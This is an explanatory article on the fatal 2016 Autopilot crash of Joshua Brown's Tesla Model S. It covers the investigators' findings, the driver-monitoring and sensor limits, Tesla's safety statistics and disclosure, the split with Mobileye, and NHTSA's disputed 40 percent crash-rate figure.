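# The death of Joshua Brown in a Tesla on Autopilot, May 2016

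## The crash, and why Autopilot did not stop it

On the afternoon of May 7, 2016, a Tesla Model S drove into the side of a tractor-trailer that was turning left across US Highway 27A near Williston, Florida. The car passed under the trailer, which sheared off the car's roof, and the driver, Joshua Brown, died at the scene. Brown was 40, lived in Canton, Ohio, and owned a technology company. Autopilot, Tesla's package of driver-assistance features, was steering the car and holding its speed.

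Two parts of Autopilot were running. Traffic-Aware Cruise Control (TACC) holds the speed the driver sets and slows the car for a slower vehicle ahead in the same lane. Autosteer keeps the car between its lane markings. Tesla released Autosteer in October 2015. According to Fortune (2016), the company sent the software to customers' cars overnight and made clear that this was not full autonomy and that drivers remained responsible. The Model S also had two safety systems that worked whether or not Autopilot was on. Forward collision warning (FCW) alerts the driver to a likely frontal collision, and automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies the brakes when it predicts one.

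SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). TACC and Autosteer together make a Level 2 system, in which the car steers and controls its speed but the driver must always watch the road and be ready to take over. The system monitors the road in the driver's place only at Level 3 and above.

Two US agencies investigated the crash. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and can order recalls. On June 28, 2016, it opened preliminary evaluation PE16-007, the first formal stage of a defect investigation. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent agency that finds the probable causes of accidents and makes recommendations, but cannot enforce them. Most of the detailed evidence comes from three documents: the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With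 Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), NHTSA's report closing its defect investigation (2017), and NHTSA's separate crash reconstruction, *Special Crash Investigations* (2018).

Brown's was the first Autopilot death to become widely known, though probably not the first to happen. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Details released in fatal crash involving Tesla in self-driving mode* called him the first US fatality in such a car. Gao Yaning, 23, had died on January 20, 2016, near Handan in northern China, when his Model S hit a road sweeper. His death drew no public attention until that September, when his father spoke about his lawsuit against Tesla, according to Jalopnik's *Two Years On, A Father Is Still Fighting Tesla Over Autopilot*. Reuters' *Tesla Says It Is Investigating a Fatal Crash in China* (2016) quoted the company as saying it had "no way of knowing" whether Autopilot was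 on, because the wrecked car could not transmit its logs. Two years later Tesla confirmed that Autopilot had been on, according to ecns.cn's *Tesla confirms 'Autopilot' engaged in fatal crash in China* (2018). Gasgoo reported that Tesla also called the investigation report in the case incomplete.

### The last trip

Brown's car had no standard crash recorder, but it wrote a continuous log to a memory card. Only Tesla's software could read the log, so both agencies depended on Tesla to extract and convert the data.

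Brown left a job in Cedar Key, on Florida's Gulf coast, at 3:55 p.m. and drove for 41 minutes, first on State Road 24 and then on US-27A. Autopilot was active for 37 of those minutes. In that time, the NTSB found, the car detected his hands on the steering wheel seven times, for a total of 25 seconds, or about 1 percent of the time. NHTSA's count differed slightly, at ten detections and 26 seconds. The car displayed a visual warning seven times, and six of those warnings escalated to a chime.

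About six and a half minutes before the crash, in Bronson, Brown slowed almost to a stop and took manual control. He then switched Autopilot on for the third and last time, 6.7 miles before the crash site. Once the road became a divided highway, he set the cruise speed to 65 mph, the legal limit, and then raised it in steps. His last recorded action was to raise it to 74 mph, 1 minute 51 seconds before impact. The log shows that the car stayed very close to 74 mph for nearly two minutes, so it could not have overtaken another driver while she was doing 85 mph about a mile before the intersection, as she later told police.

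The Tesla was still going 74 mph when it hit the trailer at 4:36 p.m. Neither Brown nor the car had braked, and the steering angle had barely changed. The wreck travelled about 910 feet farther, through two wire fences and a utility pole, and came to rest in a front yard. The truck driver was unhurt.

### How long the truck was in view

US-27A is straight at this point, but eastbound traffic comes over a crest and then runs gently downhill to the intersection. The NTSB calculated a line of sight of 1,132 feet between the two drivers, based on the road's profile and standard eye heights. A car at 74 mph covers that distance in 10.4 seconds, which the NTSB presented as the most time either driver could have had to see the other and respond.

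NHTSA's closing report gave a different figure, "at least seven seconds", because the agencies measured different things. NHTSA's crash investigators took a rented sedan and truck to the site and marked the point at which the sedan's driver could see the entire truck and the whole intersection. That point was at least 787 feet from the impact, or 7.25 seconds at Brown's speed. The top of the truck would have come into view well before that, at 1,417 feet according to *Special Crash Investigations Program* (Herrera, 2018), a presentation by a NHTSA investigator.

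Neither figure measures how long the truck was an obvious danger, because a truck waiting in the median gives an approaching driver little reason to brake. NHTSA estimated that time separately, at 6.3 to 7.3 seconds. A loaded truck accelerating from a standstill at a typical 0.11 g takes about 6.8 seconds to cover the 82 feet from the median to the point of impact. The estimate assumes that the truck stopped first. Its driver said so in his second interview with NHTSA's investigators, adding that he had seen the Tesla come over the crest and thought he had time to cross. In his first interview he had said that he never saw it. A witness driving behind could not tell whether the truck had stopped or was creeping forward. At a steady 10 to 15 mph it would have crossed in roughly three to five seconds, leaving Brown less time to react to the turn. The NTSB still concluded that either driver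 could have acted in time to prevent the crash.

### Why the car did not detect the truck

The Model S had one monochrome camera behind the windshield, a Bosch radar behind the grille, and 12 ultrasonic sensors that mainly tracked slow-moving objects close to the car. Electronic Design's *NTSB Report Sheds Light on Fatal Crash Involving Tesla Driver Assistance System* (2017) gives the radar's range as 525 feet in ideal conditions, which is less than five seconds of travel at 74 mph. Emergency braking depended on the camera and the radar together, and the crossing trailer was a poor target for both.

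The camera sent its images to the EyeQ3, a processing chip made by the supplier Mobileye. According to NHTSA, the chip identified vehicles using a large set of images of vehicles' rears. This suits the ordinary highway hazard of a car approaching slower traffic from behind. The side of a trailer was not a "true" target in that set.

The radar was meant to pick up vehicles moving in the same direction as the Tesla, but the trailer was moving across the road.

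AEB would brake only if the camera and radar agreed. Carmakers set such conditions to prevent false alarms, because braking hard for no reason on a highway is dangerous. With TACC on, AEB had one fallback, which let it also respond to an object that the camera had detected but could not classify as a vehicle. The NTSB noted that the radar still had to detect the object.

The log contains no sign that the car detected the truck, either as a moving vehicle or as a stationary object. With nothing detected in the lane, TACC held its set speed, FCW gave no alert and AEB did not activate. FCW and AEB were both switched on, and investigators found no fault in either. The NTSB found that the system "was not designed to, and did not, identify the truck", and NHTSA's earlier track tests were consistent with this. But investigators recovered no camera images of the crash, so the explanation of how each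 sensor missed the trailer is inferred from the sensors' design and the lack of any detection in the log.

### How the warnings worked

Because the car was unable to detect the truck, avoiding the crash depended on Brown watching the road. Autopilot monitored him mainly by measuring steering torque, the turning force of hands on the wheel. The weight of a resting hand is enough to register, and the method cannot detect where a driver is looking.

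Brown's car ran version 7.1 of Tesla's firmware, the software built into the vehicle. When it detected no hands, it went through these steps:

1. Above 45 mph, it waited between one and five minutes and then displayed the message "Hold Steering Wheel". The wait was shorter on an open road and longer behind another vehicle. At 45 mph or below there was no warning at all, except on sufficiently sharp curves.
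2. After another 15 seconds it sounded a chime.
3. Ten seconds later it sounded a louder chime.
4. If the driver still did nothing for five seconds, it slowed the car, eventually to a full stop in its lane with the hazard lights flashing.

Touching the wheel at any stage ended the sequence and restarted the full waiting period. Under version 7.1, a driver could do this indefinitely. Tesla limited this in version 8.0 that September.

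Brown's driving that day fits this pattern. On the final trip he took an average of 16 seconds to respond to a visual warning, so he was usually reacting to the first chime. After each chime, Electronic Design reported, the car detected his hands for one to three seconds. Across his three drives that day, NHTSA counted nearly three and a half hours on Autopilot, 36 visual warnings and 21 first chimes, with hands detected 1.4 percent of the time. The louder chime never sounded. The headline of Reuters' *Tesla Driver in Fatal ‘Autopilot’ Crash Got Numerous Warnings, Officials Say* (2017) is accurate, but Brown responded to every warning, and each brief response allowed him another long stretch with his hands off the wheel.

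According to NHTSA's breakdown, the car issued no warnings in the 6 minutes 11 seconds between Brown last switching Autopilot on and the crash, although it detected his hands only once, for three seconds. The warnings were probably absent because he kept adjusting his cruise speed. NHTSA lists the speed-setting stalk among the inputs that the system accepted as signs of engagement, and Brown last used it less than two minutes before impact, within the one to five minutes that the firmware allowed. If that is the reason, the monitoring was working as Tesla had set it when it gave him no warning.

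### A "preferred" road with cross traffic

An automated system's operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds and other conditions it is designed for. Tesla defined one for Autopilot, but the software enforced only parts of it.

The NTSB separated hard constraints, which the software imposed, from soft ones, which Tesla only put in writing. Autopilot would not engage unless the driver's seat belt was latched, and Autosteer needed detectable lane markings. Where the car could not determine the speed limit, TACC would not cruise faster than 45 mph. Only the owner's manual restricted the type of road. Tesla wrote in it that Autosteer was for use "only on highways and limited-access roads with a fully attentive driver", and that drivers must keep their hands on the wheel at all times. A limited-access road is one that vehicles enter and leave by ramps, so no traffic crosses it. The manual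 was not entirely clear about which roads were allowed, because the quoted phrase could cover any highway, while another passage confined Autosteer to highways with entry and exit ramps.

US-27A has no such ramps. It is a four-lane rural road with a wide median, and side roads, businesses and private driveways open directly onto it. The software nonetheless classed it as a "preferred" road, where drivers could set any speed up to 90 mph. State Road 24, where Brown had spent most of the trip, was "non-preferred" because it has no center divider, but Autopilot still worked there at up to 5 mph over the limit. The classification was based on whether a divider separated cars from oncoming traffic. It did not consider crossing traffic, which the sensors could not reliably detect.

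The type of road also did not affect how soon version 7.1 issued a warning. According to the NTSB, Tesla introduced that factor in version 8.0. NHTSA's report lists road class among the factors in the timing, but it came out after version 8.0 was released.

### What investigators could not establish

The NTSB concluded that Brown was not paying attention to the road, but it could not determine why. Tests found no alcohol or other drugs in his blood, nothing suggested fatigue, and his phone records showed no call or text near the time of the crash.

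The best-known explanation, that Brown was watching a film, rests on weak and conflicting evidence. On July 1, Fortune (2016) reported a Florida Highway Patrol sergeant's statement that there had been a portable DVD player in the car. The truck driver's lawyer relayed a witness's claim, which he said he could not verify, that a Harry Potter film was still playing after the crash. Reuters reported the same day that two men who had gone up to the wreck disagreed. One said he could hear the player and that a trooper had told him the film was showing, while the other said no film was playing. According to Electrek, the Highway Patrol then said that neither the DVD player nor a laptop also found in the car was running after the crash.

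NHTSA's later reconstruction contradicts even the first of these statements. It reports that neither the police nor NHTSA found a portable DVD player in their inspections. There was a laptop with a disc drive, but no discs. The laptop was probably mounted on the far side of the front passenger seat, too far away to swing in front of the driver. Brown's injuries indicated that his head was turned to the right, which is consistent with distraction but does not prove it, and NHTSA did not determine whether he was watching a film. His family's lawyer told Reuters that the story was "unequivocally false". The NTSB's evidence is less definite, because although its investigators found no sign that any device was in use, damage made their examination of the phone and one laptop inconclusive.

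There is better evidence that Brown trusted the system. He drove 32,565 miles after receiving Autosteer, 81 percent of them on Autopilot. A month before his death he posted a video that he said showed the car saving him from a collision. "I am VERY impressed," he wrote in a comment quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Driver in fatal Tesla autopilot crash was ‘very impressed’* (2016). The NTSB cited overreliance on automation in its statement of probable cause. Overreliance may explain why he felt able to look away, but not what he was doing in the final two minutes.

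It is also unclear whether the truck driver was impaired. He had a duty to yield to the Tesla, and the Highway Patrol cited him for failing to do so, a noncriminal violation. Blood drawn about an hour and a half after the crash contained 3.1 nanograms per milliliter of THC, the main psychoactive compound in marijuana. A single low reading like this is weak evidence about impairment, because THC falls steeply within hours of smoking, yet regular users can still carry up to 2 nanograms per milliliter after a week without the drug. Nobody established when or how he had last taken it. The trooper who oversaw the blood draw saw no signs of impairment. The driver refused an interview with the NTSB, which concluded that it could not determine his level of impairment, "if any".

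## What Tesla and Mobileye said and changed in 2016

### When Tesla disclosed the crash

The public learned on June 30, 2016, that Autopilot had been on when Brown died. NHTSA announced its investigation that day, and Tesla published a blog post titled "A Tragic Loss". Tesla wrote that it had informed NHTSA "immediately", but it told the agency on May 16, nine days after the crash, according to Fortune's *Tesla Confirms It Knew About Fatal Crash Before $2 Billion Stock Offering* (2016), a Reuters report. The wrecked car could not transmit its data, so Tesla first heard of the crash from local authorities. A spokeswoman said Tesla heard "shortly" after the crash but gave no date. NHTSA then waited more than six weeks before announcing anything, and the NTSB found out only after NHTSA had opened its investigation.

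Tesla also offered an explanation in the post, writing that neither Autopilot nor Brown had noticed the trailer's white side "against a brightly lit sky". Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, added on Twitter that the radar "tunes out what looks like an overhead road sign" to avoid false braking, as IBTimes UK's *Tesla Autopilot death* reported. Nobody can check Tesla's claim about the sky without camera images of the crash, and the camera could have missed the side of a trailer in any light. Musk's account of the radar is plausible, but nothing in the car's log confirms it.

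### The May share sale

Tesla sold stock two days after it told NHTSA about the crash. It raised at least $1.46 billion on May 18 and 19, and Musk sold nearly $600 million of his own shares in the same offering, according to Farrell Fritz's *Why is the SEC Investigating Tesla Motors?* (2016), a law firm's analysis. The offering documents did not mention the crash.

A company selling shares in the US must disclose material facts, those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. Loomis and Task (2016), in *Elon Musk Says Autopilot Death ‘Not Material’ to Tesla Shareholders*, argued that the death was material because Tesla had vigorously marketed Autopilot as safe. Musk answered by email that it "is not material to the value of Tesla". Their magazine then pointed out that Tesla, in a securities filing days after the crash, had warned of a "material adverse effect" from claims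 over Autopilot.

In a reply that Fortune (2016) printed in full, Tesla argued that the warning in the filing was about product-liability claims, and that nobody had brought one over this crash. It also pointed to its share price, which fell from $212 to $206 on the morning after the announcement but closed above $216. One day's trading is weak evidence of what investors would have wanted to know in May. Peter Henning, a law professor at Wayne State University, told Reuters that Tesla probably should have disclosed the crash because its circumstances raised doubts about a technology important to the company's future.

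An important question is when Tesla learned that Autopilot had been on. According to Tesla's timeline, an investigator first retrieved the car's full logs on May 18, the day the sale began, and the company finished reviewing them in the last week of May. Tesla did not say which day it learned this. It also argued that the date did not matter, because a crash on Autopilot was "a statistical inevitability" that did not change its view of the system's safety.

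The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces these disclosure rules, was looking into the matter by July 11, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *SEC Is Reportedly Investigating Tesla for Not Disclosing Autopilot Death* (Gandel, 2016). No outcome appears to be public. The SEC also formally investigated Tesla's statements about its Model 3 car from June 2016 to May 2017, according to Carscoops. That separate investigation ended without enforcement action, Gizmodo Australia reported.

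### One death in 130 million miles

Tesla defended Autopilot mainly by comparing death rates. The Truth About Cars' *NHTSA Investigating Tesla Model S Following Fatal 'Autopilot' Crash* (2016) quotes the figures from "A Tragic Loss": one known death in just over 130 million miles on Autopilot, against one per 94 million miles for all vehicles in the US and roughly one per 60 million worldwide. Musk seems to have relied on the same numbers when he told Fortune that if every car had Autopilot, it would save about half a million of the more than one million people killed on the roads each year, since one death per 130 million miles is a little under half the worldwide rate.

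A single death says very little about the underlying rate. The usual model for rare, independent events is the Poisson distribution. If the expected number of deaths over some distance is λ, the probability of seeing exactly *k* deaths is e<sup>−λ</sup>λ<sup>*k*</sup>/*k*!. The standard 95 percent interval for one observed death runs between two values of λ:

- At λ = 0.025, there is only a 2.5 percent chance of one or more deaths.
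- At λ = 5.57, there is only a 2.5 percent chance of one death or none.

Dividing 130 million miles by each value gives a range from one death per 5.1 billion miles to one per 23 million. The data are therefore consistent with Autopilot being far safer than the average US car or four times as deadly. If its true death rate had equaled the US average, the chance of no more than one death in that distance would still have been 60 percent. At the worldwide average, it would have been 36 percent. CleanTechnica's *1st Tesla Autopilot Fatality … After 130 Million Miles (Updates)* (2016) quoted a similar objection on the day of the post.

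The count was probably also wrong, because it left out Gao Yaning's death in China that January. Tesla had called Brown's death the "first known fatality", which allowed for earlier ones. Counting Gao's death gives two in 130 million miles, or one per 65 million, which is worse than the US average and about equal to the worldwide one. The confidence interval is still wide, from one per 537 million miles to one per 18 million.

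Tesla made a stronger claim in its reply to Fortune, writing that before the crash it had "robustly validated" Autopilot as better than human drivers. It cited more than 100 million miles without a confirmed death. At the average US rate, there is about a one in three chance of driving 100 million miles without a death. Tesla also mentioned internal data on how well the cars controlled themselves, but gave no figures.

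More miles would have narrowed the interval, but the comparison would still have been unfair. Tesla told owners to use Autosteer on highways, and major highways have fewer deaths per mile than other roads. The US average covers every kind of road, and its death count includes pedestrians, motorcyclists and people in old cars with poor crash protection. The Teslas were new, expensive and heavy, and their owners were not typical drivers. Drivers also choose when to use Autopilot, and if they take over in bad weather or confusing traffic, those riskier miles count as manual driving.

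A fairer test would compare the same cars on similar roads with Autopilot on and off. Tesla wrote in the post that its data showed a "statistically significant improvement in safety" over purely manual driving (quoted by WRAL TechWire). The death figures cannot support that claim, and the post contained no other figures that could. NHTSA's later figure of a 40 percent drop in crashes came from different data on airbag deployments.

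### What firmware 8.0 changed

Tesla announced version 8.0 of its firmware on September 11, 2016. The rollout began on September 21, according to *Tesla updates software to improve radar* (2016), an Associated Press report, while the NTSB dates the fleetwide update to September 23. The new version changed how the car detected obstacles and how it responded to inattentive drivers.

Until then the radar had only supplemented the camera. Tesla's *Upgrading Autopilot* (2016) said the car would now be able to brake on radar alone, even if the camera detected nothing. The difficulty was false alarms. Metal reflects radar strongly, and a curved surface can amplify the reflection, so a soda can on the road may look like a large obstacle. An overhead sign just past a rise in the road can appear to be in the car's path, and GPS does not measure height accurately enough to show whether the car will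 pass under it.

Tesla's solution had several steps:

1. The new software drew on six times as many radar objects as before, using the same hardware.
2. It combined radar snapshots, taken every tenth of a second, into a three-dimensional picture. By comparing them with the car's speed and expected path, it judged whether an object was real and whether the car would hit it.
3. At first the cars would not brake for stationary objects on radar alone. They would record where the objects were, and compare the moments when the software would have braked with what the driver did.
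4. If several cars passed an object safely, Tesla would add its location to a list of things to ignore.
5. Once the data showed that false braking would be rare, the cars would start to brake gently on radar alone. The force would increase with the software's confidence, reaching full strength at about 99.99 percent certainty of a collision.

Cars pass a fixed sign or bridge repeatedly, so it ends up on the list. A trailer across the road would not be on the list, so the car could treat it as an obstacle. Because the system had to collect data first, owners did not necessarily get full protection on the day they installed the update.

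The other change was to the warnings. Version 8.0 issued them on a new schedule and added a lockout, so drivers could no longer restart the sequence indefinitely. The NTSB describes the new rules in two places in its report, and the descriptions do not match:

| Rule in version 8.0 | Body of the NTSB report | Appendix C of the same report |
|---|---|---|
| First warning above 45 mph on a "preferred" road | After 2 minutes, or 3 minutes behind another vehicle | After 3 minutes |
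| First warning at 8–45 mph on a "preferred" road | After 10 minutes | Not specified separately |
| What triggers the lockout | Alerts on three separate occasions | Any three warnings in one trip, or no response within 5 seconds of the second chime |
| How long it lasts | One hour, or until the driver restarts the car | The rest of the trip or ignition cycle |

Tesla's release notes, reproduced in Electrek's *Tesla releases the details of its new radar processing technology*, said that a driver who "ignores repeated warnings" could not use Autosteer again until the car was parked. NHTSA wrote that the lockout lasted for the rest of the drive. All of these accounts describe a new penalty for repeated inattention, but they differ on what counted as inattention.

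### Would version 8.0 have saved Brown?

Musk told reporters that the 8.0 update "probably" would have prevented the crash, according to *Tesla says it's improving Autopilot by boosting radar* (Fowler, 2016). He also predicted that it would cut Tesla's accident rate by more than half. Neither Fowler's report nor Tesla's post mentions a test with a trailer crossing the road. A year later the NTSB wrote that current Level 2 systems still could not reliably identify and respond to crossing traffic. This general judgment was not based on tests of 8.0, but it does not fit well with Musk's confidence in the radar.

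The lockout supports his claim better. All six chimes on Brown's last trip came before he last switched Autopilot on. Under either of the NTSB's descriptions, he would have lost Autosteer after the third warning and could not have used it at the crash site unless he had restarted the car. But if Tesla counted only warnings that a driver ignored completely, he would have kept Autosteer, because he eventually responded to every warning. He might also have responded sooner if he had known about the penalty.

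The shorter warning intervals would probably not have helped Brown in the final minutes. If his last speed adjustment restarted the timer, even a two-minute limit would not have run out before impact. The longest wait for a warning above 45 mph fell from five minutes to three on preferred roads, but a United Nations regulation then being prepared would require a first warning after 15 seconds.

In Version 8.0, the timing of the warnings depended on the type of road, but the NTSB found that drivers could still use Autopilot on any road with adequate lane markings. The car also still monitored attention mainly by checking whether the driver's hands were on the wheel.

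### The split with Mobileye

Mobileye, the Israeli company that made the camera's processing chip, first responded to news of the crash by saying that emergency braking systems of that generation were designed for rear-end collisions, not for vehicles crossing the car's path. Carmakers and other suppliers later told NHTSA much the same.

The two companies announced their separation at the end of July, and each hinted that it had ended the partnership, according to Electrek's *‘Tesla Autopilot was going to hurt our interest’, says Mobileye*. Mobileye would keep supporting the EyeQ3 chips in existing Teslas but would not supply later versions of Autopilot. Tesla said Mobileye could not keep up with Tesla's product changes, and Musk called the split "inevitable".

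The dispute became more hostile on September 14, three days after Tesla announced version 8.0. Mobileye's chairman, Amnon Shashua, told Reuters that his company had ended the relationship because Tesla was "pushing the envelope in terms of safety". Fortune's *Mobileye Says It and Tesla Are Never Ever Getting Back Together* (2016) carried the interview. Shashua objected that Tesla boasted about what Autopilot could do while telling drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. Tesla replied that it had never described Autopilot as self-driving and had continuously reminded drivers that they were responsible.

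The next day Tesla gave a different account of the break, in Fortune's *Tesla Responds in Spat With Former Partner Mobileye* (2016). A spokeswoman said that after Mobileye learned Tesla was developing its own vision system, it tried to make Tesla drop the project, pay more and keep using Mobileye's products. When Tesla refused, she said, Mobileye withdrew support for future hardware and then implied that safety was the reason.

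Mobileye responded on September 16 in a securities filing, described in Fortune's *Mobileye Says It Warned Tesla Against Enabling ‘Hands-Free’ Driving* (2016). It said it had raised concerns about hands-free driving with Tesla's top executives as early as May 2015. According to Mobileye, Musk then promised Shashua in person that drivers would have to keep their hands on the wheel, but Tesla released Autopilot with hands-free use anyway. Reuters could not verify these exchanges, and Mobileye declined to provide further evidence.

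The records from Brown's car confirm one part of Mobileye's complaint, that Autopilot let drivers take their hands off the wheel for minutes at a time. They cannot show what Musk promised or why the companies separated. The account of the promise comes only from Mobileye, although a company takes a legal risk if it misleads investors in a securities filing. Tesla's spokeswoman is the only source for the demand for more money.

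Both companies also had commercial reasons for their accounts. Mobileye supplied 27 carmakers, had about 70 percent of the market, and had just agreed to develop self-driving cars with BMW and Intel, according to Globes' *Mobileye chairman slams Tesla on safety*. A fatal crash involving its chip could harm that business, and Shashua said openly that association with Tesla's approach would hurt his company's interests. Tesla was selling Autopilot and preparing to replace Mobileye's technology with its own, so it would not have wanted customers to think that a leading supplier had left over safety.

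Both accounts could be true. Mobileye may have objected to hands-free driving in 2015 but left mainly because Tesla was becoming a competitor. By its own dates, Mobileye kept working with Tesla for more than a year after first raising its concerns, including the nine months after Autosteer reached customers.

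## NHTSA's defect investigation and the disputed 40 percent figure

While Tesla and Mobileye argued in public, NHTSA was deciding whether the cars had a safety defect. *ODI Resume* (2016), the notice that opened the investigation on June 28, 2016, called for an examination of the design and performance of any automated driving systems in use when Brown crashed. The investigation initially covered an estimated 25,000 Model S cars from 2015. By the time NHTSA closed it on January 19, 2017, it covered 43,781 Model S and Model X cars from model years 2014 to 2016.

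NHTSA's closing report, *ODI Resume* (2017), covered automatic emergency braking (AEB), how Autopilot kept drivers informed and engaged, other crashes on Autopilot, and Tesla's software updates. NHTSA identified no defect in AEB or Autopilot, and no incident in which either had failed to work as designed.

### Emergency braking and crossing traffic

Shortly after the crash, NHTSA took a 2015 Model S and a 2015 Mercedes C300 to a test track. Testers drove each car toward a vehicle that was stopped, moving more slowly or braking. They ran these tests with the driver in full control, with adaptive cruise control on, and with both adaptive cruise control and lane centering on. Both cars avoided a collision in most of the tests, and cruise control usually braked hard enough without help from automatic emergency braking.

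NHTSA then tested both cars with a realistic dummy vehicle that crossed their path or turned left in front of them. Neither car responded effectively. In 2011, a research project sponsored by NHTSA had similarly found that emergency braking systems usually recognized a crossing vehicle "very late or not at all". A crossing vehicle is in the sensors' view only briefly, and responding to it would have risked more false alarms.

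To find out whether the technology had improved since then, NHTSA surveyed a dozen carmakers and several major suppliers. None said that its emergency braking systems through model year 2016 were designed to brake for crossing traffic.

The tests and the survey are good evidence that Tesla's AEB was normal for its time. They do not show whether a car with this limitation should have been able to steer itself along a road that trucks cross. AEB is a backup for a driver who is watching the road, and Autopilot made it easier for drivers to stop watching.

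### When misuse counts as a defect

Tesla had told drivers to pay attention and Brown had not, but under US law that does not automatically clear the manufacturer. The rule comes from a case about truck wheels that General Motors said had broken because owners overloaded their trucks with campers. Leventhal (1975), writing for a federal appeals court in *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation, a Corporation, Appellant*, held that a vehicle has a defect if it suffers a significant number of failures in normal operation, which includes "reasonably foreseeable" owner abuse. A manufacturer can defend itself by proving that the abuse was unforeseeable.

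NHTSA applied this rule to automation in an enforcement bulletin in September 2016, midway through its Tesla investigation. NHTSA (2016) wrote that a partly automated system may be an unreasonable risk if it lets drivers give up control but does not adequately allow for foreseeable situations in which an inattentive driver must take over again. The bulletin was not binding, but the situation it described closely resembles Brown's crash.

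In its closing report, NHTSA examined how long drivers take their eyes off the road, using a General Motors study of cars with similar automation. Most glances away lasted three seconds or less. Most of the Tesla crashes that NHTSA reviewed developed in less than three or four seconds. Brown had apparently been distracted for at least seven seconds. NHTSA called distractions that long "uncommon, but foreseeable", so they counted as the kind of misuse that can make a design defective.

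NHTSA then ordered Tesla to explain what kinds of misuse it had considered and what it had done about them. Tesla's engineers had considered drivers who stopped paying attention, fell asleep or became incapacitated. NHTSA wrote that Tesla had tested and validated solutions before releasing Autopilot widely, and that these appeared to have addressed any unreasonable risk from misuse.

That last step has little visible support. NHTSA did not describe Tesla's tests or give their results. It cited the hands-on-wheel warnings and the lockout that Tesla added in firmware 8.0, but Brown's car had no lockout. A later improvement is not evidence that the original design was adequate, although it may help explain why NHTSA saw no need to go further.

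In its report, NHTSA was also lenient about where drivers could use Autopilot. It listed four things that designers of Level 2 systems should consider, including restricting use on roads the system was not intended for. It then noted, without criticism, that Tesla let drivers decide where to use Autopilot. Some of the crashes NHTSA had reviewed happened in city traffic, in construction zones or at intersections, which it called inappropriate places for such systems.

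NHTSA closed the case because it had not identified a "defect trend" and did not think further examination was warranted. It added that closing the investigation "does not constitute a finding by NHTSA that no safety-related defect exists". It described driver misuse of partly automated cars as an emerging issue that it would keep monitoring. It later opened a much larger investigation into Autopilot.

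Consumer Watchdog, a California advocacy group, objected the same day. Its *In "Midnight Action" NHTSA Ends Probe of Fatal Tesla Florida Crash* (2017) quotes the group's privacy director, John Simpson, who said NHTSA had wrongly blamed the driver instead of Autopilot and Tesla's "aggressive marketing". He argued that the name "Autopilot" suggested the car could drive itself. NHTSA had written that concerns about the name were outside the scope of its investigation. Simpson also criticized the timing, on the last full day of the Obama administration, and suggested that officials might be hoping for jobs in the industry. He offered no evidence for that beyond their haste and their failure to promise otherwise.

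### Where the 40 percent came from

NHTSA wrote in its closing report that Teslas' crash rate "dropped by almost 40 percent after Autosteer installation". This became the report's best-known sentence, though it had little to do with Brown's crash. The agency calculated the rates before and after each car received Autosteer by dividing the number of crashes that set off an airbag by the miles driven. The report showed the two rates in a bar chart but gave neither the crash counts nor the mileage. Musk quoted the sentence on Twitter the day the report came out.

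The underlying numbers became public almost two years later, and Quality Control Systems Corp.'s *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019) set them out:

| | Airbag crashes | Miles counted | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Autosteer | 86 | 64.8 million | 1.33 |
| After Autosteer | 192 | 235.9 million | 0.81 |

The fall is 39 percent, so NHTSA's arithmetic was correct. But the "after" figures cover all driving once Autosteer was installed, including miles driven manually, as NHTSA disclosed in a footnote. Even with perfect data, the comparison could not show how safe the cars were while Autosteer was steering. The data ended in July 2016, so they do not reflect the changes in firmware 8.0.

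The cars also gained emergency braking and collision warning over the same period. These features arrived before Autosteer, but some of the "before" miles were driven without them. Niedermeyer (2019), in *NHTSA’s Flawed Autopilot Safety Study Unmasked*, wrote that he had doubted the figure from the start because the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety had found that these two features cut frontal collisions by 40 percent. Quality Control Systems Corp. pointed out that NHTSA could have checked for this by looking at Teslas of the same model years that never received Autopilot. NHTSA had not asked Tesla for data on those cars.

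Tesla kept using the figure. In March 2018, after Walter Huang died in California when his Model X crashed on Autopilot, the company said the US government had found that Autopilot reduced crash rates by as much as 40 percent. NHTSA contradicted this in May, according to a Reuters report in Insurance Journal (2018). The agency called its analysis a "cursory comparison" that "did not assess the effectiveness of this technology". It said it had only wanted to see whether cars with Autosteer crashed more often, since that might have called for further investigation. A rough calculation is reasonable for that purpose, but NHTSA had not described it that way in 2017.

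### The lawsuit for the data

In February 2017, Quality Control Systems, a small statistics company in Maryland run by Randy Whitfield, asked NHTSA for the data under the Freedom of Information Act, the US public-records law. NHTSA promised a response by mid-April, but none came, and the company sued in June. The agency refused the request in July, saying that releasing the data would probably cause Tesla "substantial competitive harm". According to Safety Research & Strategies' *New Analysis Challenges Bold Tesla Claims*, NHTSA also claimed an exemption for internal deliberations. Safety Research & Strategies is a consultancy whose president often works with Whitfield.

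In a ruling on September 30, 2018, Judge Dabney Friedrich found the arguments for secrecy unpersuasive but did not decide the case for either side. She wrote that NHTSA's supposedly deliberative method appeared to be "a straightforward mathematical calculation". The government released the data that November, 641 days after the request.

Whitfield was not a neutral party. *Dubious record for highway safety agency in public information lawsuits* (Wolfe, 2019) reported that he had worked as a consultant for plaintiffs' lawyers, although he said no client had paid for his lawsuits. His company said it had no financial interest in Tesla or its competitors. It published the data, so anyone can check its arithmetic.

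Tesla and NHTSA have since had more success with similar arguments. In April 2026 a federal judge ruled partly in their favor in a Washington Post lawsuit over other Tesla safety records, according to Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026). The judge accepted that crash narratives and the cars' software versions were confidential.

### The missing miles

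To calculate the two rates, NHTSA needed to know each car's mileage when it received Autosteer. It asked Tesla for that number. Tesla instead supplied the last mileage reading before installation and the next one after it, and for many cars one or both were missing. Quality Control Systems Corp. sorted the cars by what Tesla had reported:

| Mileage readings around installation | Cars | Crashes before | Miles before | Crashes after | Miles after |
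|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both readings, identical | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 million | 64 | 52.8 million |
| Both readings, with a gap between them | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 million | 45 | 63.2 million |
| Only the reading after | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 million |
| Neither reading | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 million |

The remaining 135 cars barely affect the totals.

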